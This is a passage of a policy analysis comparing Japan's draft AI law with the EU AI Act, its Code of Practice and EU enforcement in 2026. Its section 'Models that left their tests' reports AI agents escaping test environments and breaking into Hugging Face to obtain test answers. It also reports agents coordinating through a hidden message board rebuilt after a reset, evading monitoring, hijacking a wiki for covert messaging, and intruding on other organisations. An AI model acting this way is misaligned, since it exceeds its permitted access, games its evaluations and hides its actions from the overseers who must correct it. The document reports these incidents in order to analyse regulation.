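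That may be acceptable for harms that build up slowly, because officials can step in before most of the damage occurs, but the plan targets harms that may happen once and be irreversible. If a model has helped someone make a biological weapon, an order to improve its filters comes too late, and no order can recall an open-weight model people have already downloaded. Emergency orders would help if officials had early warning, but Jiji and Kyodo mention no power to skip the recommendation stage. The working group has also rejected the direct penalties its members discussed in October.

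Japan made a different choice in privacy law the same year. Jiji Press' *Japan to Fine Repeat Personal Info Rule Violators* (2026) reports that in April the government proposed fines for businesses that repeatedly commit serious violations. The Diet passed the amendments on 10 July. Chambers' legal guide *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) describes the aim as removing the financial incentive for large-scale violations that existing tools "have not fully deterred". Those tools included on-site inspections, demands for reports and recommendations to stop violations, which are similar to the powers planned or reported for AI.

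The comparison has limits because the size of the privacy fine depends on what the company received. According to A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated*, the conditions for the fine include that the company received money or something else of value in connection with the violation and that more than 1,000 people were affected. An AI developer that skips a safeguard may save money, but it receives no separate payment that the government could take away.

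A more relevant condition is that the company must have failed to take reasonable care, which the regulator has yet to explain in guidelines. The Diet was therefore willing to accept a direct penalty that depends on an unsettled standard. The same approach could work for the clearest failures in AI safety, such as releasing a highly capable model without any test for dangerous abilities, while recommendations could be used for disputed cases.

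### The reported fine, prison term and inspections

*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the Pakistani technology site Paktechstan, gives much more detail about the penalties. It reports that businesses that disobey orders could be fined up to ¥100 million (about $628,000) and that individuals could face up to a year in prison. Officials could also inspect companies with inadequate safeguards, punish false reports and publicly name companies that ignore recommendations or orders, according to the article. Faisal expects the government to submit the bill during the ordinary Diet session of 2027, which usually opens in mid-January.

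The Jiji and Kyodo reports on the same outline mention none of these penalties or inspection powers, and Faisal gives no source for them. The 18 November draft did not specify the type of penalty or the maximum. The details are unconfirmed but plausible, since the 2024 draft law included inspections and the privacy regulator can already conduct them. A fine of ¥100 million would be small for the companies the law targets. Public naming might worry them more, especially if they sell to Japanese banks and government agencies.

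### What the companies asked for

The working group heard from six companies on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from the United States. The Cabinet Office did not publish the papers from Sakana AI and OpenAI, so the public cannot compare OpenAI's requests with the eventual plan.

Anthropic wanted more regulation than any other company whose position Nihon Jiji Shimbun describes. It told the group that voluntary efforts were insufficient and supported clear rules, with government oversight, for developers of the most advanced models only. It proposed binding duties to report serious incidents and to produce a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept a single evaluation and a single report, and asked Japan to count reports made under the Hiroshima Process towards the legal duty. Anthropic is already subject to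 rules in California and the EU, so a Japanese law that accepted the same documents would add little to its costs. Regular reports would still give Japanese officials information from before an incident, which the current outline does not provide.

Google advised against a rigid approach and asked the government to avoid duties that apply before a company offers its AI. If Japan required incident reports, Google wanted them to fit the existing system for reporting cyber incidents and to cover cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. It is sensible to avoid requiring two reports on one cyberattack, but limiting reports to damage in Japan is harder to defend, because a model that breaks into a server in Germany may also be in use at Japanese companies. Google also argued that safety standards should apply to every provider, whatever its size or nationality and whether or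 not its models are open-weight.

SB Intuitions, which develops AI models in Japan, was most concerned about foreign competitors. It warned that if the law did not cover services provided from abroad, the burden would fall disproportionately on companies that took precautions in Japan. It wanted the rules to work the same way wherever a provider or its servers were located. It also asked the government to request only the information it needed and to avoid excessive demands for trade secrets.

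The outline circulated a week later reflects many of these requests. In it, the group promised to align the rules with those abroad, take account of trade secrets, avoid duplicate procedures and include foreign services. The outline does not include Anthropic's half-yearly reports or the kind of pre-release duty that Google opposed. It is impossible to tell how much the hearing influenced these choices, because the secretariat had presented its four-part proposal at the same meeting and members had raised several of the same concerns in October.

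### Reaching companies abroad

On 11 November, Kyodo reported that the scope of regulation still needed discussion and might include American developers. A week later, the working group wrote that the law should "naturally" cover foreign services that people use to a certain extent in Japan. Jiji's report on the bill outline suggests that the government has OpenAI and Anthropic particularly in mind.

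Japan's privacy law applies to companies outside Japan when they handle information about people in Japan in connection with supplying them goods or services, according to PwC's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026). An AI law could cover foreign companies through a similar link to customers in Japan.

Enforcement would be harder, and the published accounts do not explain how it would work. For example, they do not mention a duty to appoint a representative in Japan or a power to restrict the service of a company that ignores an order. The government has some leverage over Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which all sent representatives to the hearing and want to do business in Japan. It would have much less over a developer with no staff or assets in the country. An indirect penalty depends on that leverage at every stage, from demanding information to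 collecting a fine.

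## The EU: what the AI Act and its Code of Practice require

The EU already has binding versions of most of the duties that Japan is still drafting. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce the risks they pose, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out specific steps and deadlines for meeting these broad duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises developers through its AI Office, but developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model.

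According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Which models have "systemic risk"

The AI Act covers any company that makes a general-purpose model available in the EU under its own name, wherever the company is based. Article 53 requires each of these companies to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The duties on testing and incidents apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread widely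 through products built on the model.

Under the AI Act, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to measure, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total has such capabilities. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but its *Article 51*, which reproduces the official text as of 27 July 2026, still has the original figure.

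A developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Developers usually learn this before the model crosses it, because they allocate computing power before they start training. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission therefore expects developers to estimate the total computing power before the main training run. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two weeks begin then. The notification must include the estimate, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the developer reached it. The Commission can therefore learn of a model before it is trained, but it relies on the developer's own estimate.

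The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria, in Annex XIII of the Act, include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. Designation partly solves the problem raised in Japan's working group, that developers will need less and less compute to reach a given capability. A developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months.

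A developer above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It must show that its model exceptionally does not present systemic risk, for example with benchmark scores well below those of the leading models. Under the guidelines, it cannot rely on safeguards such as filters, because a highly capable model still has systemic risk with them in place. They count towards the separate duty to reduce that risk. The developer must comply while it waits for an answer, so submitting a weak argument does not delay its duties. The duties end when the Commission informs the developer that it accepts the argument.

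The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In July 2025 they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to raise the threshold or make it quicker to contest. Companies that adapt someone else's model would mostly be unaffected, because the guidelines treat them as developers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

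### The four duties in Article 55

Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to:

1. Evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, which is the Act's term for red teaming.
2. Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, releasing it or using it.
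3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay".
4. Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The duties apply in full to open-weight models with systemic risk, although the Act exempts many other openly licensed models from part of Article 53. Article 54 also requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before releasing a model there. The AI Office can contact the representative instead of the developer. If the representative believes the developer is breaking its obligations, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

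The Act generally exempts models that a company uses purely for its own internal processes, but according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The guidelines add that a model's life begins when its main training run starts, so the developer has to manage risk from then on. However, the most demanding steps in the Code are only due when the developer releases the model.

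Article 55 does not name the risks to test for, set a level of acceptable risk or give a deadline in days. The EU normally leaves such details to harmonised standards written by European standards bodies. Until one exists for these models, the Act allows developers to rely on a code of practice.

### Writing a safety framework

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code, including Yoshua Bengio, who also led the *International AI Safety Report*. They published the final version on 10 July 2025, after nine months of work. One of the vice-chairs reproduces the full text online in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025). The Code's Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments for developers of models with systemic risk.

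The developer must first finalise a safety framework, within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. A company without a framework must therefore deliver one within about seven weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold.

For each main risk, the framework sets out tiers of measurable capability and the safeguards the company would need at each tier. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The AI Office can use these estimates to plan, though the company may give them as broad ranges.

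The company must review the framework at least every 12 months after release, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate or is not being followed. The review must record any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them.

### Identifying the risks and testing for them

The Code requires every signatory to examine four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
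- loss of control
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The first three are close to the risks in Japan's plan. The fourth goes beyond that plan, and none of the three categories on OpenAI's scale covers it. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk they identify, they write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate", which makes companies' estimates hard to compare.

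While developing a model, the company must run lighter, often automated evaluations at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training compute. It must complete a full assessment before release.

The standards for the full assessment address several weaknesses in current testing. Evaluators must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as potential misusers could, and try to prevent the model from deliberately underperforming. They must also test the safeguards by attacking them. Where appropriate, they should have access to the model's written reasoning and to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible.

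Under the Code, evaluators also need enough time, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Apollo Research had three days with OpenAI's Astra. This suggests that outside testers sometimes get considerably less time than the Code sets out. It does not prove that OpenAI, a signatory, fell short, because the 20 days include designing the tests and analysing the results, and OpenAI also used other evaluators.

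### Bringing in outside evaluators

The Code also generally requires developers to have outside evaluators test the model. The evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of the developer and have expertise in the risk they are testing for. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test runs without permission.

The first of two exceptions is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model must have been on the market before the Code appeared or have passed a full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. The exception therefore applies mainly to smaller or cheaper versions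 of existing models, and not to a new flagship that is clearly more capable than its predecessor.

The second exception applies if the developer searches early and cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer can then proceed without outside testing, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can test for nuclear or biological risks, so this exception could apply in practice. A developer might also get no qualified applicants because it offers poor terms.

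Outside evaluation continues after release. The developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe or safer" exception applies. It cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. Evaluators can publish their own findings, and the developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

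### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Once it has the results, the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable under the criteria in its own framework. It must include a safety margin for errors in the tests, future gains in capability and safeguards that fail. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, and then assess it again. A model already on the market may have to be withdrawn.

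The Code also sets security requirements, which correspond to the fourth duty in Article 55. At a minimum, the developer must plan for attacks by insiders and by criminal groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. Insiders include AI models that might copy themselves out of the company's systems. The security requirements for a model end once the developer publishes its parameters, because they can no longer be stolen.

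Another commitment covers who inside the company is responsible for risk. Among other arrangements, the Code accepts making the executives who run research or products responsible for managing risk, while a different executive monitors how they do it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis published in October, finds that this part of the commitment needed the most clarification and offers companies a checklist. Separating the two roles gives someone senior a reason to object to a launch, although both roles may still report to the same chief executive.

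### Delivering and updating the model report

The developer explains its decision in a model report, which it must give to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The report has to explain why the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It includes all relevant evaluation results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The developer cannot redact anything unless national security law requires it.

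A developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the developer promptly provides an interim report. The interim report must give its reasons for proceeding and any major changes to the wider risk landscape. For a model released on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra, the full report could arrive as late as 24 September. The developer need not provide the evaluation results and samples until then, though the AI Office would need them to check the developer's reasoning.

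The developer must update the report if something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, such as new tools that make the model more capable, a serious incident, or better testing methods that cast doubt on earlier results. The Code allows a "reasonable amount of time" for the update. If the developer plans to change the model itself in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. It must give the AI Office any updated report within five business days of approving it, though it can use the 15-day extension here too.

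The developer must also provide an update for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. When companies replace their flagship models every few months, the AI Office will learn mostly from reports on new models.

The public is entitled to much less information than the AI Office. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The Code therefore relies mainly on the AI Office to find weaknesses in a developer's case.

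### Reporting serious incidents

The Code replaces Article 55's "without undue delay" with four deadlines, each counted in calendar days from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying of model weights out of secure storage, by an outsider or by the model itself | 5 days |
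| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines seem to reflect how quickly damage can spread more than how grave it is, since the deadline for reporting a failing power grid is shorter than the one for a death. A developer must report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm, even indirectly. The Code allows late reports in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

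The first report covers when the incident happened, who was harmed, the chain of events, the model's role, the developer's response and any recommendations for the authorities. The developer can leave gaps if it notes them. It must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of the resolution. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies somewhat less reluctant to file one.

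The time limits do not apply to near misses, such as a model almost escaping a test environment. A near miss might still require the developer to review its framework or update its model report, in which case the AI Office would learn of it later and less directly. Japan's draft plan has a similar gap but, as far as its published details show, includes no model report that would partly fill it.

Developers must also look for incidents by checking sources such as police reports, news coverage and social media, and must make it easier for users and businesses to report problems. The reporting deadlines start only when the developer becomes aware of an incident, so without this duty a company could avoid reporting by not looking.

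### What signing the Code changes

Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds every developer of a model with systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that use other methods.

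This certainty is limited because the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Signatories had a further advantage in the first year, before 2 August 2026, because the AI Office promised to treat those that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Two days before that date, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had explained how its safety and security work corresponded to the Code.

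The Commission lists 28 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller companies that are unlikely to have a model with systemic risk. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's copyright and transparency requirements. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, as PPC Land reported, and is still not on the list. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on it either.

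A company that does not sign the Code has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission assesses whether its methods satisfy Article 55. The company is not bound by the Code's five-day deadline for cyber incidents, for example, but it has to show that its own practice avoids undue delay. Article 55 also does not expressly require outside evaluators. The Commission will probably still use the Code as a benchmark, because it has already accepted it as adequate. Not signing therefore gives a company some flexibility, but the Commission may reject its approach.

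### The Digital Omnibus left the duties alone

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028. The delays do not affect the duties on general-purpose models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows no changes to Articles 51 to 55.

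The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the legal position of codes of practice by removing the Commission's power to approve a code formally and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The stated reason is that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity, under which authorities start by assuming that a developer complies. Developers that follow a harmonised standard do get that presumption. The Commission still assesses whether a code is adequate, and developers can still rely on one that passes. But the Commission has lost a possible way of giving the Code more force against companies that have not signed it.

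The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). The office can therefore examine a chatbot and the model behind it together, without dividing the work with national authorities.

### Self-assessment or approval

Under the Code, a developer defines acceptable risk, runs many of the tests, judges the results and releases the model without needing the AI Office's approval. Critics object that the company that would lose the most from a delay also decides whether one is necessary. They argue that a model that might help someone make a biological weapon should need approval before release, as medicines and aircraft do.

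Several non-profit groups made a milder version of the criticism in an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories argue that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. They want the existing rules fully enforced and, in Uuk's summary, do not call for approval before release.

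The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter called it "the best framework of its kind in the world". The main argument for their approach is that self-assessment under the AI Act has legal consequences. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Unlike the penalties planned in Japan, these fines do not require the developer to have disobeyed an order first. A developer that hides a bad result or ignores its own criteria therefore takes a legal risk that it did not face under the voluntary promises of 2023 and 2024.

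Defenders can also point out that the duties adapt to new risks. Signatories must use methods that are at least "state of the art", so the required standard rises as testing improves, and they must look for risks beyond the four in the Code. A fixed approval test could soon be out of date. But the leading developers do much of the research that determines the state of the art, and with such a flexible standard a regulator may find it hard to prove that a particular company should have done better.

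Approval would also require enough experts to judge each model quickly, which the EU may not have. In 2025 the chairs and vice-chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that the Commission's hiring procedures were too slow to attract the best candidates. An understaffed office that had to approve models would either delay harmless releases or approve dangerous ones after a superficial check. But the same shortage also weakens self-assessment, because fines deter misleading reports only if someone can detect them.

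The timing of the model report is a more specific weakness, and easier to fix. The AI Office should receive the framework at least about a week before release, but it may not see the evidence about the model itself until the day of release, or the full results until three weeks later. The Commission can still restrict a model that runs on the developer's servers, but for an open-weight model it would be too late. The EU could require developers to submit the full report several weeks before releasing their most capable models, without requiring approval. The AI Office would then have time to question a weak safety case and, if necessary, use its existing powers while they could still prevent harm.

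## How the EU has used its enforcement powers since August 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. By 6 December it had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had also answered questions about models that broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The Commission had not announced any fines or orders to change or withdraw a model.

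### From a question to a fine

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can send a developer a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) explains that a company risks a fine if its answers are false, incomplete or misleading. If a company does not reply, however, the Commission can first send a second request, and the company faces a fine if it ignores that one too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

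Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and to demand the necessary access. The Commission can do this when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can fine a company solely for refusing access.

The Commission does not seem to have used Article 92 yet, although EU officials have had access to some models. In May, *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (Landauro, 2026) reported that OpenAI had offered access to a new model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet covered access. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Cornelißen. The Commission said in December that it had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies, so ENISA probably got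 access by agreement, in which case the companies could have negotiated the terms.

Under Article 93, the Commission can order a developer to meet its obligations or reduce a risk, and it can restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. It can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The Commission would normally talk to the company first, and the company can then offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, publicly mentioned recalls in connection with OpenAI's agents, but no order had followed by early December.

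Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, about a thousand times the unconfirmed ¥100 million maximum in Japan's plan.

### Models that left their tests

The first cases came from tests that had gone wrong before the Commission had these powers. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but the company did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had escaped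 a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test they were taking.

Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* summarises a fuller account that OpenAI staff gave at a security conference on 5 August. Several copies of the model had used an internal software tool as a message board and shared ways around their restrictions. OpenAI found the board and reset it, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. The monitoring system had missed this behaviour, and staff discovered it only about two months later, after heavy traffic from the models caused an outage. Late detection is a problem for any incident-reporting law, because developers can report only the incidents they notice.

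On 31 July Anthropic said that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Irregular, the security firm that later tested Astra, had given the models internet access because of a "misunderstanding". Neither Anthropic nor the three organisations had noticed the intrusions until that week.

More cases emerged in September. Researchers found that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another in roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. Less than a week later, other researchers described a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a public repository of Ruby code.

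### How the EU found out

According to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026), Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. He also called for the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

The Commission's account is different. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that on 31 July a Commission official told reporters both companies had informed it privately before the incidents became public. Euractiv also links to its own story about OpenAI notifying the EU of the break-in under the AI Act. Both accounts could be true, since a private notice to the Commission would not have reached members of parliament. But the official did not say how much warning the Commission had received. Anthropic can have given only a few days'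 notice, because it had just found out itself.

The wiki incident raises more doubt about whether companies report on time. The Commission confirmed in early September that OpenAI had filed an incident report, and Regnier told reporters that the EU had seen "many losses of control recently", according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). He would not say when the report had arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the incident happened in the spring and that OpenAI's leaders knew of it weeks before they confirmed it publicly. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as Article 55 requires. They also cannot tell whether the company thought the law required it to report the hijacking or did so as a courtesy.

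### The August requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on Monday 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers. Other accounts are less precise but consistent with that date. Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission was using its powers "this week", and Cornelißen places the requests at the end of the month.

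The often-quoted figure of more than 30 companies mostly refers to copyright enforcement. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that these companies had received questions about copyright. They had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal inquiries. The safety questions went to a smaller group, which she did not name but which included some developers of the most advanced models. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

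The Commission asked how these developers protect their models and physical infrastructure so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These are sensible first questions because they concern parts of the Code of Practice that the public cannot check.

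The choice of recipients is harder to defend. Virkkunen explained that the Commission did not send requests to every developer because it was already in close contact with some of them. OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, and the Commission did not say whether either had received a formal request in August. Informal contact is quicker and may produce franker answers. But Article 101's penalty for misleading answers applies to formal requests, so the companies with the most capable models may have faced less legal risk when speaking to the Commission than smaller companies with incomplete copyright documents.

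### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

By October the Commission had changed its approach. On 9 October Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission was demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks. The AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (14 October 2026).

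The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. On 24 November, Uuk described these as requests for additional information, so they may have been a further round after the October requests.

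OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to the Commission. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. Opening an investigation would not mean that it had found a breach.

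The Commission has so far put formal questions to two leading developers and received answers. Japan's government, relying on a duty that carried no penalty, could not always get them. The possibility of a fine may have helped the Commission, although OpenAI and Anthropic had been talking to it before it could fine anyone. There is no evidence yet that enforcement has made either company's testing safer. The break-ins at Hugging Face and the three other organisations all happened before 2 August, and any later improvement could just as well be a response to the embarrassment, lawsuits or pressure from American authorities.

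### Whether the Act covers a model under test

The companies were testing their models when the break-ins happened, so the AI Act may not cover the incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market or in service. Küsters argues that this exemption probably puts the Hugging Face incident outside the EU's reporting rules, because the evaluation was internal and the model unreleased, and because Article 55's reporting duty applies to developers with a model on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the law was never written with agents escaping during tests in mind, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service.

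A Commission official said that the AI Office will not enforce the AI Act during the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU.

The comparison makes sense as policy, because the victims suffer the same harm whether or not the developer has released the model, but the law supports it less well. The exemption in Article 2(8) depends on whether a model is on the market or in service, and a company whose model escapes has not offered it to anyone. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a simulated environment, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition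 well.

The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies in Europe, points out that Sol was already released and available in the EU when the incident became public. The exemption covers only what happens before release, so OpenAI could not easily use it for Sol. OpenAI could still argue that the unreleased model caused the breach, and the Commission would then need detailed evidence of what each model did.

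Another approach would focus on risk assessment instead of reporting. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 and the Commission's guidelines give this some support, since both cover a model's development. But if Article 2(8) excludes testing before release from the whole Act, Article 55 cannot apply to it, and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

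The duties already applied to new models when the break-ins happened, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. A company could also object to being fined for conduct that ended before that date. The Commission would have a stronger case against failures that continued afterwards, such as a late report or an unfixed weakness.

Küsters wants the Commission to use the Code of Practice, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism to clarify how developers should report serious incidents during testing before release. There is a precedent in aviation, where independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as commercial ones. Adding the clarification to the Code would be quick and would cover most of the leading developers, which have signed it. But if the critics are right about Article 2(8), neither the Code nor guidance could force an unwilling company to report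 these incidents, and the EU would have to amend the Act.

### Staff, complaints and whistleblowers

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Two days later, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quoted a Commission official who put the AI safety team at 38 and the compliance team at 34, out of 145 people in the whole AI Office. The figures of 36 and 38 probably describe the same unit, which is well short of the 100 people that the experts behind the Code's safety chapter wanted.

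*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the AI Office was expanding by 38 people, but the Commission had only proposed these posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget (Soares). In the meantime, the office can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and on a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, who supports its work on testing.

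A team of this size can read documents from a handful of companies and follow up on them, but it would find it much harder to evaluate several frontier models at once, each for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. Most of the companies that received the August requests, however, were asked about copyright.

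The AI Office also relies on other people to report what companies leave out. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three confidential channels. Anyone can use a complaint tool to report AI systems that the office supervises. Businesses that build products on someone else's model can use a second channel if they suspect its developer of breaking the rules, and people who work with the developers can use a whistleblower tool.

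The whistleblower tool could matter most for incidents during testing. An outside victim may never discover a break-in or learn whose model was responsible, as happened at first with Hugging Face, but employees and contractors can read the internal records. In October the Scientific Panel's experts warned Virkkunen that many incidents may be going unreported and that leading companies were building more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices.

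### The pressure to go further

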